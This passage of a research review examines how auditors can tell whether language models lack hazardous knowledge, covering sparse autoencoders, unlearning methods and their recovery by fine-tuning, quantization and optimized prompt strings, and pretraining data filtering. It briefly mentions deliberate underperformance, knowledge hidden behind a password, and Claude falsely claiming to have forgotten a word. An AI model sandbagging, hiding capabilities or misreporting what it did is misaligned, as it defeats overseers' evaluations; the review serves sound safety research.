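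An auditor could estimate the full number of features from the overlap between two lists, as ecologists estimate fish populations, only if the model holds a definite number of features. Two lists of 32,768 entries with 42% in common would suggest a total of about 78,000. Paulo and Belrose doubt that such a definite number exists. They regard an SAE's entries as one useful way of dividing the space of activations, which someone else could divide differently.

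### Looking for a true list

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the idea that a true list exists. Their theory assumes that each vector is an exact sum of a few "atomic" features. They prove that the atomic list is essentially unique if the inputs cover enough combinations of those features. Any shorter list that reproduces the vectors exactly must use at least twice as many entries for some vectors. They also prove that, under suitable conditions, an SAE too small to hold every atomic feature will recover the most common ones first, so lists of different lengths should have those features in common.

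They tested these predictions on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 entries, about 70% of the entries had matches in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their entries, compared with at most 15% for an older statistical method. As the lists grew, more specific entries replaced some broad ones, but the broad ones came back in the longest lists. Combining features would explain the disappearance, and the theory predicts the return.

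These results make the differences between lists weaker evidence against a true list, at least for common features. But Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models, which turn text into vectors for purposes such as search. They also do not know how many atoms there are. Even if their theory holds for models like Claude, it predicts that an SAE of limited size will leave out the rarest features, which an auditor looking for hazardous knowledge may care about most.

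Researchers can compare an SAE's list of features with the true list when they use artificial data. For *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) generated vectors of 64 numbers from 256 known features, with an average of at most about eight present at a time. He trained 200 SAEs on this data, most with 256 entries and some with 512. The reconstructions were nearly perfect, but no SAE recovered the full list. If every SAE had matched each of the 256 features with its own entry, there would have been 51,200 matches, but there were only 215 (0.42%). The SAEs rebuilt the vectors differently, and the share of entries active at once was 10 to 28 times the true share of features present.

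Doubling the training time in one setting made almost no difference, and neither did a more common training procedure, which Plascencia used for another 3,300 SAEs. Doubling the number of entries helped more, but the entries still matched only 3.6% of the features. The experiment shows that an accurate reconstruction can come from the wrong list of features. However, Plascencia used a basic type of SAE without later improvements, and he does not claim that recovery is impossible. The compressed-sensing formula, *k* ln(*N*/*k*), gives about 28 dimensions for this problem, ignoring its constant factor, so 64 may well be enough in principle.

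Researchers auditing a real model cannot make this comparison, so they rely on indirect scores, such as how well a description predicts when an entry will be active. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study of SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points. These SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several such evaluations.

### The unexplained remainder

SAEs trained on language models also leave part of the activations unexplained. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variation, so up to 35% could be missing from the reconstruction. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) asked in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* whether longer lists would eventually account for the rest. Using published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, they subtracted each reconstruction from the original vector, then tried to predict the remainder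 from that vector with a linear formula.

About half of the remainder was predictable in this way, although the share varied from 15% to 72%. The predictable part shrank as the lists grew, which is what we would expect if it contained features that longer lists include. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant across SAEs of very different sizes that used about the same number of entries at once. If that pattern continues, longer lists alone will never account for everything. Allowing more entries to be active reduced the unpredictable part but made the description less sparse.

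Engels and colleagues found that the unpredictable part probably contains fewer undiscovered features than the predictable part, because an SAE trained on it reconstructed it less well and learned entries that were harder to interpret. But an auditor cannot ignore it as noise, because leaving it out harmed the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest. The model therefore uses something in the unpredictable part, though nobody can say which knowledge it supports.

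Larger SAEs also mostly did poorly on the same passages as smaller ones. If an auditor finds that several SAEs all lack an entry for some concept, their agreement may therefore not be independent evidence that the model lacks the concept.

### Rare concepts and specialised autoencoders

Rare concepts go missing because the loss is an average. Suppose one entry would reduce the loss by 0.01 on one token in a thousand, and another would reduce it by 1 on one token in a billion. The first lowers the average loss by 0.00001 and the second by 0.000000001. The common entry therefore lowers the average 10,000 times as much, although the rare one reduces the loss 100 times as much on the tokens where it applies. Entries for detailed hazardous knowledge are likely to be of the rare kind.

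An auditor can change the average by changing the training text. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started with a general SAE for Google's Gemma 2B and a 9,200-token sample of physics papers. They searched a large collection of web text for similar passages, collected 13.9 million tokens, and continued training the SAE on them. To measure coverage, they listed the ten tokens that each entry promotes most strongly and counted how many tokens from physics papers appeared on any of these lists. The specialised SAE covered many more of the rare tokens than one trained further on the whole collection. A test with toxic text gave similar results.

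The frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet suggests why this works. If a concept is mentioned ten times in 10 billion tokens, and all ten mentions end up in a selection of 10 million tokens, its frequency rises from one mention per billion tokens to one per million. An SAE with about a million working entries would then have a reasonable chance of learning it.

Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss so that the worst-reconstructed examples counted most. This captured more rare concepts, but the entries controlled the model less precisely. Both changes still require someone to choose a subject and supply sample text. A specialised SAE could help a biosecurity expert explore what a model represents about a known branch of biology, but it won't reveal a danger in a field that nobody selected. A rare token on one of the ten-token lists shows only that some entry promotes that word, not that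 the SAE has found the facts about it.

### Decomposing the weights

All these lists come from activations, so they can include only features that some input activates. Parameter decomposition, which Shi and colleagues treat as a separate family of methods, instead splits the trained weights into components. This appeals to auditors because, if the components add up to the original weights, no part of the weights is left out.

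That would not by itself make the components a list of what the model knows. As with the matrix of 20,000 facts, many different sets of components can add up to the same weights, so the method needs a further rule to choose between them. One possible rule is to choose components so that any one input needs only a few of them. Applying that rule requires a set of inputs, and if none of them makes the model use a hazardous fact, nothing in the rule would lead the method to give that fact its own component. The fact would still be contained in the sum of the components, but an auditor could not identify it.

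Searching a model's neurons or directions for facts also produces many chance matches. In an informal pilot study on Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open-weight model, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 24,576 entries seemed to contain 41 that reliably tracked a class of things in a knowledge base. But 23 random directions passed the same test, partly because one class, "human", made up 63% of the test cases. No entry passed a stricter version that also required it to beat the best of 24,576 random directions. The SAE was trained on very little data, so this result is weak evidence about larger SAEs.

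The same study searched the weights for neurons that promote the tokens of 13 common programming idioms. All 13 searches seemed to succeed, because a control of 500 random directions produced no matches. But the search had covered about 396,000 neuron directions, and a control with that many random directions matched the idioms at about the same rate. A control has to cover as many directions as the search because testing more directions produces more chance matches. If a useless direction has a 5% chance of passing a test, a search through 24,576 of them will produce about 1,200 apparent discoveries.

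### What a missing feature shows

If an auditor finds no entry for a concept, that result applies only to one SAE, trained on one layer and one set of text, and to one way of searching its list. The entry may exist with a misleading description, or an SAE trained with a different random seed may have included it. The concept may also be in another layer, or in the part of the model's activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Several entries may also represent the concept together. For example, Templeton and colleagues note that a model could specify New York City with one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State.

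The boroughs give a rough idea of how weak the evidence is. Claude knew all of them, and the search found entries for 60%. Suppose that an auditor starts at even odds that a model knows of some place, and that the search never finds an entry for a place the model has not learned about. After a failed search, the probability that the model knows of it is still

0.4 / (0.4 + 1) ≈ 29%.

For a concept so rare that the search would find it only 5% of the time, the probability barely moves, from 50% to 49%.

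Showing that a model lacks a fact is harder than showing that it lacks a feature, because even a complete list of features would leave out the facts that connect them. For the same reason, finding a feature does not show which facts the model knows. The largest SAE for Claude had a feature that responded to discussions of biological weapons, including general remarks about why they are hard to detect. That feature shows that the model represents the subject, but not that it knows how to make a weapon.

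### Uses for an incomplete list

The researchers who found these gaps still see uses for SAEs. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing one to suit the task, and Paulo and Belrose call the entries a "pragmatically useful" way to break up the activations. An auditor looking for leads can use an incomplete list, which may include entries that nobody would have thought to request.

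In one test, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, and it claimed that it had, though it cannot do this. Among the features active just before the answer, they noticed one for inner conflict, which nobody had trained a probe to detect beforehand. When they artificially strengthened this feature, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget.

Monitoring requires an even less complete list, since a developer who wants a warning whenever a conversation turns to biological weapons needs only one feature that activates reliably on that topic. Templeton and colleagues hope features can be used this way but say their work does not yet show that any feature is useful for safety. A developer would still have to test how often the feature fails to activate on dangerous requests and how often it activates on harmless discussions, such as a history lesson.

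## Tests of whether unlearned knowledge is still in the weights

When a developer claims to have removed knowledge from a model, an auditor at least knows what to look for and often has the original model for comparison. The usual evidence of removal is a low score on a benchmark such as WMDP. But a model can score badly on facts its weights still hold, so researchers have tried to bring unlearned knowledge back. If it returns too easily, it was probably still in the weights.

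### How unlearning changes a model

Developers train a language model by showing it text and computing a loss, which is high when the model finds the text improbable. They then adjust the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, adjusts them in the opposite direction on the text to be forgotten, called the forget set. This can ruin the model, so many versions also train it normally on other text, the retain set:

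loss = −(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

α is the weight given to the retain set. A related method, negative preference optimization (NPO), treats the forget set as answers to avoid and limits how far the model can move from the original.

RMU, which Li and colleagues published together with WMDP, works on the activations instead. It fixes a random direction *u* and a length *c*, then trains the model so that the activation vector *h* for each token of hazardous text moves towards *cu*. The loss for a passage, summed over its tokens, is

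loss = Σ ‖*h* − *cu*‖²

A second term keeps the activations on harmless text close to their original values. When the model reads a hazardous question, its later layers receive little meaningful information.

Neither method finds where a fact is stored and deletes it. Shankar and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent adds a new round of changes that leaves the underlying representations largely intact, rather than reversing the original training.

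A low score after unlearning could mean that the facts are gone, that the model still holds them but does not use them, or that the model is broken. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports a case of a broken model. Gradient ascent cut Llama 3.1 8B's score on WMDP's biology questions from 76.3% to 26.0%, about what guessing would give, but also cut its score on the general knowledge test MMLU from 60.3% to 23.5%. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) compares twelve methods and finds that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates their success because it ignores the model's free-form answers.

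### Relearning some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose that it dated from 1949 instead, and that the model had learned that year. If unlearning truly removes the answer, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In the terms of information theory, the weights and the answer should have zero mutual information. Deeb and Roger estimate whether this holds with a test:

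1. Choose facts that the model knows and that nobody could guess from one another.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on a random selection of them, the practice facts.
4. Test the model on the others, the held-out facts.

If unlearning only taught the model to avoid the answers, fine-tuning it to give some of them should undo that avoidance and bring back the held-out answers too. If unlearning removed the answers, the held-out ones should stay lost, because the facts used for fine-tuning don't state or imply them. For example, knowing when the WHO was founded doesn't help date an unrelated event. To check that the two sets are independent in this way, Deeb and Roger require that fine-tuning on the first set not improve the held-out score of a model that never saw either set.

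Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with four collections of facts: major events of the twentieth century and their years; MMLU questions, regrouped into ten categories with little in common; WMDP questions, excluding those that tested skills or overlapped with others; and randomly generated names and birth years, which they first taught the model. Each test used 628 practice facts and 157 held-out ones. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent with a retain set, RMU, and fine-tuning on wrong answers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the knowledge to be kept fell by no more than 5%. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but tested them as multiple-choice questions, because a method should remove the fact and not just one wording of it.

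They measured the result as

recovery rate = (held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning) / (held-out accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning)

For facts from pretraining, the main round of training on a vast amount of text, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. This somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned, because guessing also gets some answers right. If the original model scored 65% on four-choice questions, an 88% recovery rate would mean the unlearned model scored about 57%. Guessing gives 25%, so the unlearned model would have regained 32 of the original's 40 points above chance, or 80%.

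The birthdays gave a different result. An early version of the list included some names twice with different dates, an error found during peer review. With a corrected list, fine-tuning on the practice birthdays did not bring back the held-out ones. Unlearning may have removed them, or the test may have failed to detect them, since random pairs have nothing in common and practice on some might not affect the others. But when Deeb and Roger trained birthdays into one group of layers and ran gradient ascent only on other layers, which should have left the stored facts in place, the test did recover the held-out birthdays.

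Facts from a short extra round of training therefore seem easier to remove than facts from pretraining. If so, benchmarks that teach a model invented facts before unlearning them may make unlearning look more reliable than it is. One of these is TOFU, which uses fictitious authors.

### Why judge unlearning by fine-tuning

Roger argues for this standard because the failure of known prompts and probes to bring out a fact is reassuring only until someone finds a better prompt or probe. Fine-tuning on facts of the same kind also trains the model to try to answer, which makes deliberate underperformance less of a concern. By this standard, he considers the methods they tested much closer to training a model to refuse than to removing information.

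One objection is that the test may be too strict. Suppose someone removed everything about Harry Potter from a model, but the removal left a pattern that let the model recover the missing facts after learning a few related ones. Roger replies that such a pattern could still reveal the information. For instance, if someone had replaced every fact with its opposite, an adversary who noticed could reverse the answers. The definition based on mutual information leads to the same conclusion, since the pattern would depend on the facts removed.

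Under that definition, some of the methods also have a weakness, because their changes to the weights depend on what the right answer was. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the right answer, and training on every wrong answer makes the right answer the only one left out of training.

### Brief fine-tuning on other text

Deeb and Roger's test gives the model hundreds of the forgotten facts, but others have recovered knowledge with much less. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested a model whose score on WMDP's biology questions RMU had lowered from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set, which excludes the material to be forgotten, raised the score to 62.4%. The gain was roughly 400 questions, far more than five examples could have answered. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) criticize such tests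 in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, but even they regard this result as evidence of weak unlearning.

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), Hu, Fu and colleagues found that small amounts of harmless, loosely related text can return an unlearned model to its earlier behaviour. Recovery was not always exact. In one failed attempt, the model was asked to continue a passage from a Harry Potter novel and produced memorised text from elsewhere in the book.

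Researchers disagree about what kind of text restores forgotten answers when a model is fine-tuned on it. In tests on a benchmark called BLUR, closeness of topic mattered most. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that the form of the sentences matters more. Fine-tuning on text about the same people or things in a different form did not restore the answers, but fine-tuning on sentences of the same form about other subjects did. If this is right, it strengthens the case that the answers were still in the weights, because text about other subjects could not have supplied them.

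*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible explanation of why fine-tuning on related text can bring back knowledge unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, even if the text includes none of the deleted examples. Unlearning makes the model less likely to give answers that contain the knowledge, but it may leave the content of those answers unchanged. Fine-tuning can then make them more likely again. The explanation does not cover RMU.

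### Recovering knowledge or teaching it

Feng and colleagues object that fine-tuning can raise a model's score even when the model has no knowledge to recover. They used Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU and so could not have known about its fictitious authors. They fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about these authors and tested it on other questions from the same set. Its accuracy rose significantly, apparently because the questions share patterns that help a model guess. An auditor who saw the same rise in an unlearned model might conclude that fine-tuning had recovered hidden knowledge.

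A prompt can also carry information. Łucki and colleagues had a program search for a string of 100 tokens that, placed before each question, led the unlearned model to answer nearly 55% of the biology questions correctly. Feng and colleagues estimate that the answers to that many questions amount to about

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits,

while 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits. The string therefore had room for the answers. This does not show that it contained them, since the search used fewer than ten questions, although it also drew on the original model, which knew many of the other answers.

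To support their argument, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, then used that model to find such a string. When they gave the string to the ordinary version of the model, its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have supplied answers, or it may have helped the model use what it already knew.

Feng and colleagues recommend that tests add as little information as possible and check more than one format. Deeb and Roger's design largely meets Feng and colleagues' objection because it uses facts that cannot be guessed from one another. Fine-tuning on the practice birthdays did not restore the held-out ones, so the procedure does not produce right answers by itself. The birthday result is less reassuring for MMLU and WMDP, where the wording of the options may contain clues like those in TOFU. The best control would be to apply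 the same fine-tuning to a model that never learned the facts, such as one trained on filtered data.

### Rounding the weights

One test is to quantize the model, which means storing each weight in fewer bits. Developers often do this to save memory. With four bits, a weight can take only 16 values, so nearby numbers round to the same one. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that unlearned models tended to recover forgotten knowledge at four bits, while at eight bits they behaved much as they did at full precision. Rounding adds no information to a model, so if it consistently restores correct answers, the unlearned weights must still have held the knowledge.

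Sadhu and colleagues explain that this happens because the weight changes are so small. In the methods they tested, the changes to individual weights were 47 to 828 times smaller than the gap between neighbouring four-bit values, so most weights round to the same value as they would have without unlearning.

It is less clear how much knowledge returns. Sadhu and colleagues cite the 2024 paper for recovery of up to 83%, but they found much smaller effects themselves. After gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, rounding raised the biology score only from 26% to 31%. The largest rise on any WMDP subject was 13 points, in Qwen3 8B, and many scores stayed the same or fell.

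Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, reported much higher recovery in three models. After unlearning by gradient ascent, rounding the weights restored 78–89% of the lost answers. After unlearning with PALU, a newer method, rounding restored 1% or less in the largest model. The disagreement may come partly from the measures. Qian and colleagues count how many forgotten questions the model gets right again, while Sadhu and colleagues compare total scores, in which answers that rounding spoils cancel out answers that it restores.

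Sadhu and colleagues also propose a method that changes only about 3% of the weights and makes each change large enough to survive rounding. It lowered Llama's biology score from 76.3% to 43.0%, and rounding lowered the score further, to 39.0%. The unlearning survived rounding, but even 39.0% is well above chance, so the model could still answer many of the questions without anyone trying to recover the unlearned knowledge.

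### Questions that take several steps

An unlearned model may fail a direct question about a fact but still use the fact when a question requires reasoning. For example, if a model is meant to have forgotten that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, a tester can ask on which continent he held citizenship. Qian and colleagues wrote indirect questions with six logical structures and measured what share of its original accuracy a model lost on each.

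NPO cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on direct questions by 71.9%, but by only 31.4% on questions that can be answered by elimination and 26.8% on questions that require reasoning backwards from a consequence that did not occur. Some methods made models more accurate on certain indirect questions than they had been before unlearning. Direct questions are sometimes the better test. RMU cut the same model's accuracy by 22.0% on direct questions and by 87.9% on questions that combine several conditions.

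These results are weaker evidence of retained knowledge than recovery by rounding, because a model may answer the questions correctly without knowing the fact. An elimination question narrows down the candidates, and the right continent is easier to guess than the right country.

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) looked for related facts that would let someone infer an unlearned one. They had a model unlearn 200 facts, collected related facts that it still affirmed, and had another language model judge how strongly these supported each unlearned fact. Taking the related facts into account lowered the measured effectiveness of unlearning by at least 20% in most settings.

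In one case, the model was no longer confident that the firm B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but it still linked the firm to the company that owns the building. That link supports a good guess that the firm created the building but does not prove it. Because Wei and colleagues took their candidates from an outside knowledge base, they could have missed links that it does not contain.

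### Why recovery is so easy

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, suggest that unlearning mostly changes the parts of a model's activations that are easiest to change back. On the texts to be forgotten, activations vary a great deal along a few directions, which reflect what the texts have in common, and much less along many others, which carry details of particular texts. Unlearning by gradient ascent mainly changed activations along the high-variance directions. Fine-tuning then reversed much of that change, often more than 90%, but far less of the change along the low-variance directions.

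Using a simplified model of training, the researchers derive the share of a change that fine-tuning reverses along one direction:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−*aσ*²*t*)

Here *σ*² is the variance along the direction, *t* is the number of fine-tuning steps and *a* is a constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, then when fine-tuning has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2% along the second. Ten times as many steps would raise that 2% to about 21%.

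Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the high-variance directions before computing the unlearning loss, so that unlearning acts mainly on the rest. They call this Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) and test it on Llama 3.1 8B with Deeb and Roger's procedure. The strongest version combines MCU with two earlier techniques. MLP Breaking pushes some of the model's internal outputs away from their original directions, and CIR filters the dominant directions out of each weight update. The table gives the accuracy on held-out facts.

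| Facts | Unlearning method | Original model | After unlearning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | RMU | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | RMU + MCU | 57.6% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| WMDP biology | RMU | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| WMDP biology | RMU + MCU | 64.0% | 28.0% | 48.7% |
| WMDP biology | MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
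| Years of events | RMU | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% |
| Years of events | RMU + MCU | 68.4% | 30.8% | 54.9% |
| Years of events | MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 68.4% | 25.9% | 30.9% |

Adding MCU to RMU alone made little difference except on the years. The full combination kept accuracy close to chance even after fine-tuning, and lowered MMLU scores by at most 1.3 points. Much of this resistance to fine-tuning came from CIR. Without MCU, the other two techniques still held accuracy after fine-tuning to 37.2% for cybersecurity and 29.7% for biology. Xiao and colleagues focused on fine-tuning, and they warn that other prompts or reduced precision might still recover the knowledge.

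### Hidden from a probe but not from fine-tuning

After RMU, Dingeto's probe identified correct options about as rarely as it did for facts the model had never known. This looks like erasure, but fine-tuning usually restores much of the lost accuracy, which suggests suppression. The results are compatible because the facts may remain in weights that RMU barely changed, in which case fine-tuning only has to undo the disturbance to the activations.

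Deeb and Roger add that some prompts can still get forgotten answers out of RMU models on which probes do poorly. This counts against Dingeto's view that a failed probe indicates that the model cannot answer unless its weights are changed.

Each test therefore supports a different claim of absence. A low benchmark score shows only that the model does not express the fact in that format, and a failed probe shows only that one method cannot read it from the activations. If fine-tuning also fails to recover the fact, that is stronger evidence that it is not in the weights. None of these tests can show that the fact was never in the training data.

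Shankar and colleagues use the term "true forgetting" only when the unlearned model is equivalent to one retrained without the data, and no method they survey achieves it.

### When fine-tuning recovers nothing

A failed attempt to recover unlearned knowledge gives a bound on how much remains, and the bound depends partly on the number of test questions. The best combination in Xiao and colleagues' experiments scored 26.4% on biology after fine-tuning. If that score came from 157 held-out questions, the number Deeb and Roger used, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 33%. The original model scored 64%, which is 39 points above the 25% expected by chance, so a true score of 33% would mean that about a fifth of its knowledge had returned.

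The result also depends on the fine-tuning data. Feng and colleagues took two models, one unlearned on multiple-choice questions and the other on running text, and fine-tuned each on both formats. Knowledge tended to return after fewer examples when the fine-tuning format matched the unlearning format. An auditor who does not know how the developer unlearned the material might choose the wrong format and find nothing.

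More computation could also affect the result. According to Xiao and colleagues' formula, a change that survives a short round of fine-tuning may not survive one a hundred times longer. They argue that even the longer round could not reliably reverse changes along the low-variance directions, but their argument relies on the same simplified model of training.

Other tests may recover knowledge that fine-tuning does not. Feng and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning tends to recover at least as much as prompts or probes do, so a failure to recover knowledge is stronger evidence of its absence when the test is fine-tuning. But Roger points out that fine-tuning would lose this advantage if developers learned to make models resist it. A model could then keep hazardous knowledge behind a password, and someone using his test would wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone. He doubts that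 any defence can withstand an attacker with the weights and decent resources, and says that the defences proposed so far have all failed.

The combination that did best in Xiao and colleagues' experiments has the same problem, because they designed MCU to make unlearning hard to reverse. With the data and number of steps they used, fine-tuning on 80% of the forgotten facts restored little of the other 20%. This result does not show whether those facts had left the weights or had only become harder to recover.

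## Keeping knowledge out during training

Data filtering avoids the uncertainty that unlearning leaves by removing documents on a topic before training. The developer can then argue from the training record that the model lacks a fact because no document containing it was used.

### A filter for hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove hazardous biology. The data came from an English web collection of about 410 million documents, or 500 billion tokens. A final training stage added 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text, including many scientific papers.

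The filter had two steps. First, a program searched every document for terms on a blocklist. To build the list, the researchers had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers that the makers of WMDP had collected on topics close to hazardous biology. They kept 6,178 terms. About 92% of the web documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. Second, a small classifier trained on 198,000 labelled examples estimated how likely each flagged document was to be on the unwanted topic. Running both steps on all the data added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

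The strong filter dropped every flagged document without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the documents in the final stage. The weak filter treated the web documents the same way but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 5.0%.

WMDP's biology questions are a poor measure of knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of them right, and three other models all picked the correct answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions from the answer options alone. O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405. They also ran a harder version of the test, in which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare the options. The last column of the table averages four tests of general knowledge, language and common sense.

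| Training data | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, answers rated separately | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

When the models rated answers separately, filtering lowered the score to roughly the 25% expected from guessing. On multiple choice, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above guessing, and the filtered models kept about half of that lead. They may have learned some of the knowledge from documents that passed the filter, worked out some answers from ordinary biology, or found further clues in the options. Extra practice on multiple-choice questions about other subjects raised the scores of both the filtered and unfiltered models by two points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the filtered models' lower scores.

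The unfiltered model had little knowledge either. The researchers trained it only until it scored about 50% on the original WMDP questions, so these results do not show how well the same filter would work on a much larger model.

### How much fine-tuning the filtered models resisted

O'Brien and colleagues tested relearning by fine-tuning their models on the papers the WMDP questions came from. The models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this text, more than ten times as much as models protected only after training.

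Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' WMDP scores. The same training soon restored the scores of models protected by Circuit Breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous topics. The Wikipedia text was not about biology, so the recovered answers had presumably been in the weights all along.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot of training in absolute terms. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone who already had suitable data could undo the filter for less than $100 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be harder to get, since WMDP's questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce and are deliberately less dangerous than the material they stand in for.

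Maiwald and colleagues ran their own test on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed all viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on the removed proteins. Fine-tuning restored the lost performance at every size. It cost more for larger models, but only about $80 for the largest. This result is consistent with the claim that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, because the fine-tuning data contained it.

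### Hazardous facts supplied in the prompt

A model that never learned a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new questions based on abstracts of the WMDP papers. They designed the questions to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A user could therefore make up for some of the missing knowledge by connecting the model to a search engine, if the information is easy to find.

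Adding Circuit Breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using abstracts supplied with the questions, but no combination of defences held up when the model was first fine-tuned and then given the abstracts. So even if an auditor shows that certain facts are absent from the weights, the model may still help with the subject.

### Confining a topic to removable weights

Data filtering depends on labelling documents correctly. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) propose a method that tolerates more labelling errors. It keeps the unwanted documents in the training data but confines what the model learns from them to a small set of weights, which the developer later deletes. They call it selective gradient masking, after the gradient, the list of weight changes that training computes from each example.

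Before training, the developer reserves part of each layer for the unwanted topic. Training then treats a document according to its label:

- If the label says that the document is on the topic, training changes only the reserved weights.
- If the label says that the document is safe, training switches the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- If the document has no label, training proceeds as usual and can change any weight.

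At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The full model exists until then, so one training run can produce a version with the knowledge, for trusted users, and a version without it.

Shilov and colleagues tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. For comparison, they trained one model with a weak filter, which removed only articles labelled as biology, and another with a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. They also applied the unlearning method RMU to a model that had already learned biology. They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model did:

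| Method | Fine-tuning steps needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 50 |
| Weak filter | 325 |
| Strict filter | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

Selective gradient masking therefore matched the strict filter without discarding three neighbouring subjects. Its resistance to fine-tuning may come partly from the model being slightly weaker, since the model also predicted general text a little less well. Shilov and colleagues allowed for this by starting the fine-tuning from an earlier checkpoint of a filtered model, and the advantage over weak filtering then disappeared in the later part of the fine-tuning.

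To measure the effect of mislabelled documents, researchers trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the models' knowledge of Spanish. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the rest of the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

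The method seems to tolerate missing labels because new learning on a topic tends to go to the weights that already hold it. Once the labelled stories had put Spanish into the reserved weights, unlabelled Spanish stories mostly changed those weights too. In models with 8 to 64 million parameters, the leak into the other weights shrank as the models grew.

These models are tiny by current standards, too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, so the experiments do not show which biological facts were missing. Training was also about 5% less efficient. Hazardous documents still enter the training run, so an auditor can no longer rely on their exclusion and has to trust that the masking worked and that little leaked.

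### Training a fresh model to imitate an unlearned one

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) combines unlearning with new weights. The method uses distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher).

The first experiment used models with 100 million parameters, one that had learned English and Korean and another that had learned only English. The researchers trained the bilingual model until its outputs in both languages almost exactly matched those of the English-only model. When they then fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A student that started from random weights and imitated the English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as its teacher. Matching the outputs of a model that never saw Korean was therefore not enough to remove the bilingual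 model's knowledge of it.

In practice, a developer who wants to remove a topic has no model trained without it to use as a teacher. Lee and colleagues therefore used an unlearned model. Its weights still held the knowledge, but its outputs no longer expressed it, so a student with fresh weights had little of it to copy. In some cases the students resisted relearning nearly as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Their resistance depended on the teacher. In a test of removing multiplication and division, one unlearning method left the teacher with 1.3% accuracy and another left it with 6.8%, and the second method produced a less resistant student.

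Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

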